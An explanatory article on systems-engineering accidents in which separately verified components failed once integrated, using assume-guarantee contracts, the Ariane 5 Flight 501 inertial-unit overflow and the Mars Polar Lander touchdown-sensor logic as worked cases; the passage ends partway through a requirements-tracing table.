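# Accidents in Which Verified or Tested Components Failed on Integration

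## What it means to verify a component, and what that leaves open

A component is a part of a system, whether hardware, software or a trained model, that engineers specify and test separately. Integration means joining components into a working system and checking the joined system. In some well-documented accidents, the system failed even though the relevant components had passed their own tests or met their own specifications. In these cases, one part depended on a false assumption about another part, the physical surroundings or the people operating the system.

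The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. NASA never heard from Mars Polar Lander after it began its descent to Mars in December 1999. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Three other space missions, in which no one died, raise similar questions. The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen main mirror. The Genesis capsule hit the Utah desert in 2004 with its parachutes unopened. Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first test flight in 2019.

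Safety engineers distinguish component-failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail, from component-interaction accidents, which arise from interactions between parts; the slides of *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* compare the two. STPA, a hazard analysis method based on the same idea, allows for accidents caused by unsafe interactions among components even when none has failed, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*.

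Researchers have long disagreed about how pessimistic to be about such accidents. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow looked only at accidents that start with a failure, and considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, or loosen the links between its parts. This reply is convincing only if somebody can find the dangerous interactions in time, which component verification is not meant to do.

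### What verification checks

NASA defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product does what its users need in the environment where they will use it. Verification checks a component against its written requirements, so if those requirements are wrong, a component can meet all of them and still be unsuitable for installation.

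The four accepted ways to verify a component are test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. According to NASA's guidance on product verification, a test yields data at discrete points under controlled conditions. Behavior between those points has to be inferred. Analysis can include "verification by similarity", in which engineers argue from the past performance of a heritage component, meaning one reused from an earlier system. This argument holds only to the extent that the new system resembles the old one.

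### The contract form

Every component works only under certain conditions, such as a particular supply voltage, a range of inputs, or an operator who answers an alarm within a set time. These conditions are interface assumptions, whether or not anyone has written them down. A contract makes them explicit. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) likens contracts to datasheets and defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumptions about the component's inputs and G is the guarantees about its outputs. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A holds (A ⇒ G).

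An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so a component whose assumption fails satisfies its contract no matter what it does.

In an invented example, a heated vessel has a pressure sensor that feeds a controller, and the controller opens a relief valve. Pressures are in kilopascals (kPa).

| | Pressure sensor | Valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | True pressure between 0 and 400 kPa | One reading a second, none above 250 kPa |
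| Guarantees | Reading within 2 kPa of the true pressure | Valve open within one second of a reading above 200 kPa |
| Test on its own | Five pressures from 0 to 400 kPa, every reading within 2 kPa | Readings up to 250 kPa, valve opens above 200 and not below |

Both components pass. The controller's designers assumed that any reading above 250 kPa meant a broken wire, so the controller discards such readings and acts on the last one it accepted. Considered on its own, this is a sensible precaution.

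The vessel is at 180 kPa when a heater fault raises the pressure to 300 kPa between consecutive readings. The sensor correctly reports 300. The controller discards the reading, acts on 180 and keeps the valve shut. Since the pressure stays above 250 kPa, it discards every later reading too. Both components have met their contracts, but the controller has done so only because its assumption was false and its guarantee therefore no longer applied.

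When components are joined, somebody must therefore show that the neighbouring components and the environment make each assumption A true, which no test of either component alone can do. Here the sensor's guarantee is too weak to make the controller's assumption true, because a sensor that is accurate to within 2 kPa at pressures up to 400 kPa may report as much as 402 kPa. The controller needs readings of at most 250 kPa, so the pair is safe only if the true pressure never exceeds 248 kPa. Neither contract includes this requirement on the vessel.

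Narter and colleagues give the general rule, which comes to this for two components:

[(A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)] ⇒ (A₁ ∧ A₂)

In words, the surroundings must ensure that both assumptions hold whenever both components meet their contracts. The formula is the assumption of the joined pair, and it carries over to the next round of integration.

It is circular to argue that the pressure cannot pass 248 kPa because the controller opens the valve at 200. The controller does that only if its readings stay in range, which depends on how the pressure behaves. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, which examines how far regulators could approve aircraft software piece by piece, warns that such reasoning from mutual assumptions can be unsound unless someone sets it up with care. In the vessel, a limit on how fast the pressure can rise removes the circularity. If the true pressure can never rise by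 more than 46 kPa in a second (50, less the sensor's error of 2 at each end), the controller will always accept the first reading above 200. Somebody who knows the heater has to establish that limit.

Written assumptions can also look adequate but be too weak. Narter and colleagues adapted an emergency-braking design in which the car's safety supervisor relied on the assumptions that urgent traffic conditions would always clear eventually and that warning conditions would too. Both assumptions hold even if the two conditions alternate forever, in which case the car never moves. They replaced both with the stronger assumption that the road keeps returning to a state with neither condition present.

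### Where a component's requirements come from

Requirement flow-down turns a requirement on the whole system into requirements on its components. In the braking example, the car must not go so fast that it would come within 1 metre of an obstacle in the next second, so when the obstacle is 5 metres away, its speed may be at most 4 metres per second. The vehicle follows a commanded speed only to within 0.5 metres per second, so the supervisor may command at most 3.5 metres per second. If the person deriving the supervisor's requirements forgets this margin, the supervisor and the vehicle will each pass every test against their own specifications, but the car will sometimes come too close to the obstacle.

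Contracts cover only the interactions that somebody thought to list. Rushby gives the example of Concorde's tyres. Their requirements are derived from those of the aircraft in the usual way, and cover strength, durability, and the weight and speed of the take-off run. They do not cover the danger that a disintegrating tyre will pierce a fuel tank in the wing, an interaction that does not cross any interface on the drawings. The hazard might not exist on another aircraft, and the only way to know is to examine the tyres on the aircraft in question. Rushby concludes that separate certification in the most general sense is infeasible, but proposes a narrower version for software, in which a contract must also cover abnormal operation by stating what each component may assume about a neighbour that has already failed.

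*Reusable Software Components* (2004), which is still active guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires the developer of a reusable component to state the component's assumptions and limitations and list the work left for the integrator. An integrator who does not meet the assumptions gets no credit for the earlier approval, and acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next.

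### Three situations behind "it passed its tests"

When people say that a component in an accident passed its tests, they may be describing any of three situations, which call for different repairs. The vessel can illustrate all three.

In one kind of failure, the component meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for the system. The controller was required to discard readings above 250 kPa, and the code does so. Further tests against the same specification will also pass. The repair is to compare the specification with the vessel, which can reach 300 kPa and needs its valve open when it does. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, often wrong or incomplete assumptions about the system under control, though this is a general judgement without a count to support it.

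A blind test is one that the component passed but that could not have shown the fault. Suppose the engineers do think to test at 300 kPa, but their test rig replaces the sensor with a stand-in whose output stops at 250. They set the dial to 300, the stand-in sends 250, and the valve opens. The log now records a pass at 300 kPa, which is worse than no entry. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined software that others had verified and found a similar case, in which a faulty stand-in for one routine had hidden an error in the specification.

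An untested condition is a simpler problem. The engineers connect the real sensor to the real controller and raise the pressure by 10 kPa a second. The controller accepts a reading of 210 and opens the valve correctly, but nobody tests a jump of more than 50 kPa between readings. None of the test results is misleading, and a reviewer who compared the test plan with the conditions the vessel can encounter would have a fair chance of spotting the gap.

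The three categories overlap somewhat, since a blind test also leaves the real condition untested, and one accident can involve more than one of them. More testing is the right remedy only for an untested condition. Engineers need a different rig to fix a blind test, and if the specification is wrong, they need to stop trusting the document they are testing against.

### Kinds of test, and proof

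An open-loop test uses fixed or recorded inputs, which the system's outputs do not affect. An example is replaying a recorded pressure history into the valve controller. In a closed-loop test, the outputs affect later inputs. When the controller is connected to a real or simulated vessel, for instance, leaving the valve shut raises the next pressure reading.

The difference matters most where small errors compound. A driving program that has learned from human drivers may drift slightly off their path into situations that were rare in its training data, where it makes further errors, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Open-loop scores are still useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores for a small sample of eight driving methods on one benchmark of each type and found that the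 rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. But some methods changed places. Planners that put safety far ahead of progress ranked high in the open-loop test, then lost points in the closed-loop test for driving slowly and running out of time.

An end-to-end test runs the joined system through a whole mission or task, from first input to final effect. NASA recommends doing the final one on the actual flight hardware in its flight configuration where possible. Under the related rule "test as you fly", tests should match the real configuration, sequence and conditions, and engineers should justify every departure. The stand-in sensor that stopped at 250 kPa was such a departure. Departures are common because testing uses more resources than any other method of verification. An end-to-end test also doesn't replace work on the components, since NASA excludes internal interfaces, such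 as calls between software subroutines, from its scope.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. Unlike testing, which checks individual inputs, a proof covers every input that the assumptions allow. The assumptions themselves remain unproven, and careful projects publish them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel. These include that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code in the ARM version are right, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory.

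These interface assumptions can fail like any others. In an April 2026 test, an AI agent ran 105 million generated inputs against a compression program that came with proofs of correctness. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a memory overflow in the runtime, the underlying software that the proofs assume is correct, and a crash in the program's archive parser, which had no proof.

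*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had reported the same pattern in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work. Most of the bugs were where verified code met something else. One server's code relied on a single call to the operating system returning a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of the request arrived. Fonseca and colleagues then built a test kit that targets those boundaries, not the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

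## Checking a reused component against its new conditions: Ariane 5

The device that measured Ariane 5's orientation and motion had practically the same design, especially in its software, as a unit already in use on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Furniss, writing in *Flight International* in 1996, counted 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with the earlier unit. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 device stopped working 30 seconds after lift-off. The rocket swerved, broke up and destroyed itself, along with the four Cluster research satellites on board.

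The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up an independent Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Search teams recovered both copies of the unit from the swamp and savanna east of the launch pad, and engineers read the record of the failure from the units' memories. A simulation that ran the unit's software on the actual flight trajectory then reproduced the failure. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions (1996) considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

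### The sequence of events

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems (inertial units), each with laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. Each unit sent the rocket's attitude (the direction it points) and motion to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. If the active unit failed, the main computer was to switch to the backup at once.

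Before launch, an inertial unit has to use gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find which way is north. Engineers call this alignment. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known position, so in flight it treats the rocket's movement as sensor error and its results are meaningless. On Ariane 5, the alignment function nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

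It did so because of a countdown requirement that was more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode 9 seconds before zero. Events that took several hours to reset began on the rocket 5 seconds before zero. If controllers stopped the clock between those two moments, they wanted to restart it quickly. A normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more, long enough to miss a short launch window. The designers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Board presumed that people did not want to change software that worked.

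The alignment calculation produces a value called the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is. It depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses, and Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The software converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. When the bias grew too large to fit, the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction.

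The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data bus (the shared line to the main computer), storing the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor. Restarting the unit in flight was not feasible because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

The backup unit shut down first. The active unit, which ran the same software and measured the same motion, followed about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the boosters tore away from the main stage. This correctly triggered the self-destruct system.

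| Seconds from the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Both inertial units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

### Why the conversion had no protection

The programmers knew that conversions like this one can overflow. But each protective check adds to the computer's workload, and they had a target of using no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each of those three was either physically limited or far below its limit.

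That conclusion was true for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, because the value cannot come near the limit in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) therefore holds that the analysis was right for Ariane 4. The Board, however, found that when the partners made this decision, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values the bias could take once alignment was allowed to run after lift-off. If the Board is right, the argument was incomplete even for Ariane 4, and 57 successful flights could not have shown this because the bias stayed within the limit on all of them.

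The assumption was also hard to find. The Board saw no direct justification for the decision in the source code, and concluded that the sheer volume of project documents had hidden it, though not deliberately, from any outside reviewer. According to Jézéquel and Meyer, the requirement that the bias fit in 16 bits did appear in an obscure part of a mission document. (They argue that a contract in the code itself would probably have saved the flight, which is disputed.)

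Nobody checked the argument again for Ariane 5 because the project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory data out of the inertial unit's requirements and specification. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used any trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

The agreement to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification contributed more to the failure than the missing check on the conversion, because it meant that a unit that would fail on that trajectory still met the specification. The supplier had followed its instructions throughout, including the requirement that the unit shut down when it detected an exception.

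The specification also omitted the restrictions on use that followed from the way the programmers had written the software. The Board thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. If the project had written down both the trajectory and the software's limit, someone could have compared them in an afternoon.

### The tests that missed it

The project qualified the flight control system at four levels: individual equipment, the main computer's software, the rocket's stages and the complete system. At each level, engineers were to check what they could not check at the previous one. This avoids duplicate work, but it depends on somebody knowing exactly what each earlier level covered.

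The supplier rigorously tested the inertial unit at equipment level against all environmental factors, going beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but engineers can rotate the unit on a turntable as the rocket would and feed in simulated accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight. The Board stated that this test would have exposed the failure, and the flight data support that conclusion. De Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's Ariane department reported in *Ariane-5* that the rocket was flying slightly slower than planned after 30 seconds, at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56. The overflow therefore did not require an unusually fast flight, and the predicted trajectory should have produced it too.

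At system level, the industrial architect (Aérospatiale, the company responsible for the rocket as a whole) ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights. They covered the planned trajectory, trajectories with a degraded launcher or unfavourable atmosphere, and equipment failures. The simulations included many items of real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. Only some open-loop tests, which did not include the trajectory, used the real unit. The Board understood these tests to be checks of electrical integration and basic communication on the bus.

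The simulated flights could not have revealed the overflow, however many were run, because the stand-in only supplied the unit's expected output and did not perform the 16-bit conversion that failed.

The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. It reversed that decision in 1992, for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified at equipment level.
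- The main computer's navigation software depends critically on precise measurements, and the electronics that would create the test signals could not reach that precision.
- Engineers can simulate equipment failures with a model but not with the real equipment.
- The unit works in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulation facility in cycles of 6, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

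The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. A system simulation has to verify the interfaces and also the whole system for its particular application, and there was a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own qualification, or its earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated it. The Board thought it clearly better to give up some accuracy in the simulation and achieve every other objective, since analysis and computer simulation can demonstrate the guidance system's precision separately.

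The Board's answer is convincing. Small errors in a test signal matter a great deal for navigation but hardly affect whether a fivefold increase in velocity overflows a number format. The difficulty of simulating failures is a reason to have a model as well as the real unit, and the project could have run some simulations with each. Only the first reason bears on whether the test was necessary, and it was mistaken, because the equipment tests had left out the trajectory. Under the Board's rule, engineers may replace a component with a simulator only after carefully checking that earlier levels of testing have covered the scope completely. That check would have revealed that the trajectory was missing.

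The Board wrote that the equipment test "would" have exposed the failure mechanism, but only that including the unit in the system simulations "could" have detected it. Testing the reused component alone is the cheaper and more reliable way to catch this kind of fault, provided that the test uses the new system's conditions.

The Board called reviews the overriding means of preventing failures, and named the review process as a contributory factor in this one. Reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the alignment software or noticed that the tests could not reveal them. The Board acknowledged, though, that the reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems and that errors like this are not easy to see. It assigned no individual blame, and the CNES chairman, Alain Bensoussan, told Furniss, "We are all at fault." Partners at several contractual levels had been involved in deciding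 which variables to protect.

### Why the backup did not help

A backup protects against faults that strike one unit and spare the other. The chance of losing both units is the chance of losing the first multiplied by the chance of losing the second given that the first has gone:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first has failed)

Suppose a random hardware fault disables a given unit on one flight in 1,000. If such faults are independent, both the main unit and its backup fail on one flight in a million. Now suppose that one flight in 1,000 produces a value that the software cannot handle. Because both units run identical software and receive that value together, when one fails the other almost always fails too. The rocket then loses both units on about one flight in 1,000, so the backup adds almost no protection against this kind of failure.

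The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for such failures, because a unit with a broken part should stop and let the working one take over. On Flight 501, however, a design error caused the exception, and the rule shut down two units whose hardware had not failed. The Board thought the rule reflected a view that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and suspected that the same view prevailed in other areas of the rocket's software. It argued that engineers should instead assume software is faulty until the best current methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

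The units could have kept sending their best estimate of the attitude. Alignment was not needed for guidance after lift-off, so a design that stopped only the alignment task would probably have left the rest of the unit working.

A backup can fail because it shares faulty data with the primary unit, just as it can when they share faulty software. On 25 January 2018, another Ariane 5 deviated from its planned trajectory. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) attributed this to an incorrect value provided to both inertial units. The mission required the units to be aligned to an azimuth, or compass direction, of 70 degrees, but they were given the 90 degrees usual for missions to geostationary transfer orbit. That value was carried over from earlier flights, and the second unit could not correct the error because it used the same value.

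### What the Board recommended and what the project changed

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists fourteen recommendations, most of which bear on reuse. The Board wanted the inertial unit's alignment function switched off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, said that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed." It also said that no sensor should stop sending its best available data and that, where feasible, an exception should stop only the task in which it occurs.

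The Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, reviewing each item of equipment that contains software, and making all restrictions on its use explicit. Engineers were to go through all flight software, identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment provides, and verify the range of every internal and communicated variable. The documents that justify design decisions should receive the same attention as the code. The Board also wanted outsiders to take part in reviews, and it wanted reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of checking that somebody had carried out a verification. This last request is central because an argument about horizontal bias did exist, and a reviewer who checked only that it existed could have approved it.

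The Board called for a test facility with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as technically feasible, and for complete closed-loop simulations before any mission.

The project accepted all of this. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement dated four days after the Board's report, ESA promised overlaps and deliberate redundancy between tests of equipment, stages and the whole system. This reversed the earlier practice of testing at each level only what could not be tested at the previous one. ESA also promised that equipment suppliers would describe how their units behave normally and in failure, and that the system's designers would tell suppliers how the units would be used in flight.

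De Dalmau and Gigou describe an organisational cause that the Board had discussed only briefly. The project had managed each piece of equipment as a single item, so the software inside it appeared only as functional requirements on the hardware, and nobody studied its detailed design or its effects on other software closely enough. After the accident, the project put embedded software under separate control and made Aérospatiale the "Software Architect", with the power to approve specifications and qualification plans. The project also began recording the flight limits of all onboard software.

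The modified inertial unit no longer runs alignment in flight, and its exception handling avoids shutting down the processor. If the processor does shut down, the unit holds its outputs at the last valid values. This is better than sending a diagnostic pattern, but the interface now assumes that the main computer will not do what the relief-valve controller did and rely on old values for long.

The simulation facility gained connections for the unit's actual processor. Furniss reported that the new measures could cost up to $320 million, when the $7 billion programme was already 20% over budget. By March 1997, ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) gave mid-September as the expected date of the second flight.

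### A procedure for admitting a heritage component

NASA notes that technology thought to be new is sometimes a heritage system in a different architecture and environment. It makes sense to be as suspicious of a reused component as of a new one until someone has compared its original conditions with its new ones. The Ariane case suggests doing this work in the following order.

1. List the component's operating limits, including the largest value that each variable can hold. Take them from the code as well as the documents, since on Ariane 5 the documents hid the important one.
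2. List every function the component performs and mark those that the new system does not need.
3. Write down what the component does on each kind of error, and what its neighbours will do with the output.
4. Trace each unusual feature to the requirement behind it, and ask whether that requirement still applies.
5. Put the new system's conditions next to each entry, in the same units. If nobody knows the new value, count the entry as a mismatch until somebody finds out.
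6. For each entry, accept the old evidence with a written reason, change the component, or retest it under the new conditions.

The fifth step can be simple arithmetic. If horizontal bias rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, a fivefold increase is safe only if the highest value on Ariane 4 was below 32,767 ÷ 5, or about 6,553. An engineer who knew the Ariane 4 values could have made this estimate before anyone built a test rig.

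For the inertial unit, the completed form might look like this. The project could have filled in every row before the launch.

| What to list | What the unit brought from Ariane 4 | Conditions on Ariane 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit | Horizontal bias must fit in a 16-bit integer, with no protection if it does not | Horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast | Calculate the bias along the new trajectory, protect the conversion, then run the real unit on that trajectory |
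| Operating limit | Two more unprotected variables, left alone on arguments about physical limits or margins | Different trajectory | Redo both arguments with Ariane 5 data |
| Unneeded function | Alignment runs for about 40 seconds after lift-off | No purpose after lift-off | Switch it off at lift-off and test that it stops |
| Behaviour on error | Any exception shuts the processor down, and diagnostic data goes out on the bus | The backup has identical software, and the main computer reads the data as attitude | Keep sending best estimates, and test an exception in both units with the main computer connected |
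| Old requirement | Quick restart after a late hold in the countdown | Different preparation sequence | Delete it |
| Environmental tests | Tested beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5 | Within the tested range | Accept the existing results |

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which publishes the standards for European space projects, now requires much of this. Its current software standard, ECSS (2025), requires a "software reuse file" that records how the project assessed the existing software and what assumptions it made. If the operating environment of critical software changes, the project must consider whether the software needs further verification. Where development records are missing and engineers cannot fully reconstruct them from the code, the project may use the software's service history as evidence, but must address how relevant that history is to the new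 environment. By that standard, the 57 Ariane 4 flights provide little evidence of how the software handles an Ariane 5 trajectory.

The standard also requires proof that deactivated code cannot start or can do no harm if it does. This rule alone might not have caught the alignment function, which was active but served no purpose. ECSS (2011), a handbook on software reuse, has a broader instruction that projects analyse all functions of the existing software, needed and unneeded, and write new requirements to prevent them from causing harm. These requirements may cover, for example, data conversion, range and error handling.

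The general verification standard, ECSS (2018), sorts products into four categories that determine how much to retest. An unmodified product needs no new qualification if the same manufacturer makes it by the same processes and its earlier tests were at least as severe as the new project's specifications require (category A). If the earlier tests were milder or different, the project must decide case by case on a "delta qualification", which covers the differences (category B). A modified product needs a delta or full qualification (category C), and a new design needs a full one (category D).

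This table might not have prevented the loss of Flight 501 even if it had existed at the time. The unmodified inertial unit belongs in category B, because nobody had tested it on anything like the Ariane 5 trajectory. But the table compares the old tests with the new specifications, and the partners had left the trajectory out of the specifications. Someone who followed the rule exactly could have found no difference, put the unit in category A and required no further tests. Engineers therefore need to compare the old tests with the new system's actual conditions, and check the specification against those conditions too.

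The classification also shows why the project's reluctance to change working software was reasonable. Switching off the alignment function modifies the unit, which moves it to category C and requires a new round of qualification. An engineer who proposes the change has to justify that extra work for a function that has never caused trouble. On Ariane 5, though, leaving the function alone seemed like less work only because nobody had counted the tests that the new trajectory required either way.

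## Carrying a system requirement down into code: Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander's engineers wrote a requirement meant to prevent what probably destroyed the spacecraft, whereas the Ariane 5 partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of a specification. The engineers put the requirement in the document for the whole system, but it never reached the document that the programmers worked from.

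NASA launched the lander on 3 January 1999 to study the climate near the Martian south pole. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project. On 3 December the lander turned to its atmospheric entry angle, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and its signal stopped as planned. It was due to transmit again 24 minutes after landing, but nobody heard from it again.

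### A probable cause without flight data

To save money, the project had decided that the lander would send no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) called this decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, because it left the builders of later landers with no clue to why this one was lost.

The board considered 33 possible failures and classed seven as plausible, meaning neither the design and test record nor the available data could rule them out. One was premature shutdown of the descent engines. The others were loss of control from dynamic effects, loss of control from an off-centre mass, a heatshield damaged by a micrometeoroid, surface conditions beyond the design limits, a landing site the lander could not survive, and a parachute or backshell that came down on the lander.

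Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled to Mars on the same carrier and also fell silent. An engine shutdown on the lander cannot explain their loss, and the board found no probable cause for it. A failure of the lander to separate from the carrier would explain all three losses, but the board thought it unlikely because the separation circuits and software had passed extensive tests.

The board had "little doubt" that premature shutdown was the probable cause, though it stated that no flight data corroborated this. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls premature shutdown "almost certain" if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, which nobody can know. This conditional wording is better because the evidence comes from the software and from tests of the legs on Earth. That evidence shows what a working lander would have done 40 metres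 above the ground, but not whether the lander was still working when it got there.

Wreckage might settle the question, but searches from orbit have not found any. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005) ruled out one candidate site, and The Planetary Society's *Discouraging the search for Mars Polar Lander* says individuals searching through single images are unlikely ever to find the lander.

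### The touchdown logic, sample by sample

The lander's three legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The lander then dropped away from the parachute and descended on its engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so the software was to cut them off as soon as any one leg's sensor signalled contact.

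The jolt of a leg unfolding can make its sensor signal contact for a few milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two readings of contact in a row as a touchdown. It could not stop the engines until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

The flow chart that JPL published uses six variables. LastTouchdownIndicator and CurrentTouchdownIndicator, shortened here to Last and Current, hold the two latest readings from a leg. IndicatorState records whether that leg has signalled touchdown. IndicatorHealth records whether its sensor seems to work, and EventEnabled records whether the software may stop the engines. TouchdownMonitor only switches the routine on and off. Put into words, the logic for one leg is:

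```
Every 10 milliseconds:
    Last = Current
    Current = new sensor reading
    IndicatorState = FALSE              <-- missing on Mars Polar Lander
    if Last and Current are both TRUE:
        IndicatorState = TRUE
    if IndicatorState is TRUE
       and IndicatorHealth is GOOD
       and EventEnabled is ENABLED:
        stop the engines

Once, at 40 metres:
    if Last and Current are both TRUE:
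        IndicatorHealth = FAILED
    EventEnabled = ENABLED
```

The software set IndicatorState to FALSE once, when the routine started about 12 minutes before the lander was due to reach 40 metres. After that, without the marked line, the variable could change to TRUE but not back to FALSE.

If a false signal began 3 milliseconds after a reading and lasted 26.5 milliseconds, as one did in a later test, it would cover the next two readings and end before the third.

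| Time | Last | Current | IndicatorState as flown | IndicatorState with the missing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE |
| 10 ms | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |
| 20 ms | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| 30 ms | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| 40 ms | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| About 63 s, at 40 metres | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| Next reading | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE, engines stop | FALSE, descent continues |

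At 40 metres, the health check examined only the two latest readings. Those were enough to detect a sensor that was stuck on, but this sensor had been reading correctly for about a minute (some 6,300 readings), so the check left IndicatorHealth at GOOD and enabled shutdown. On the next pass, all three conditions for stopping the engines were met, although no leg was signalling contact.

The missing line would have fixed this fault, but two false readings in a row below 40 metres would still have stopped the engines.

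### How likely the false signal was, and how hard the fall

A false signal always covers two readings if it lasts 20 milliseconds or more, and never does if it lasts less than 10. For lengths in between, whether it covers two readings depends on when it starts. If the start is random, a 12-millisecond signal has a one-in-five chance of covering two readings, and a 16-millisecond signal has a three-in-five chance.

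Most tests on the flight legs and on an engineering model had produced signals long enough to stop the engines. But the model's legs had unfolded so many times that they might no longer behave like new ones, whereas the flight legs had unfolded only twice before they reached Mars. Engineers therefore ran two more tests on the lander being built for 2001, in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those expected on Mars. The signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. JPL found that one leg would have stopped the engines in the first test and two legs in the second. Either result would have been enough to lose the lander, although two tests are a small sample.

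At 40 metres the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about three-eighths of Earth's, or 3.68 metres per second squared. With the engines off, the speed at the ground follows from the usual formula for constant acceleration:

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.68 × 40) ≈ 21.5 metres per second

This agrees with the board's figure of about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour), though the same report elsewhere gives about 20 metres per second. A normal landing speed was 2.4 metres per second. The lander would have hit the ground a little over two seconds after the engines stopped, with roughly 80 times the energy its designers had planned for.

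### How the requirement lost its content

The system requirements on touchdown sensing date from September 1996. The table traces each one through the software requirements specification, which the programmers worked from, to the code.

| System requirement | Software specification | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry into the atmosphere | Present | Readings began well before the legs unfolded |
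| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later 40) | Absent | Earlier readings could set IndicatorState, and nothing cleared it |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that seems to have failed | Present | Health check at 40 metres |
| Decide on touchdown from two consecutive readings of one sensor | Present | IndicatorState becomes TRUE after two true readings |

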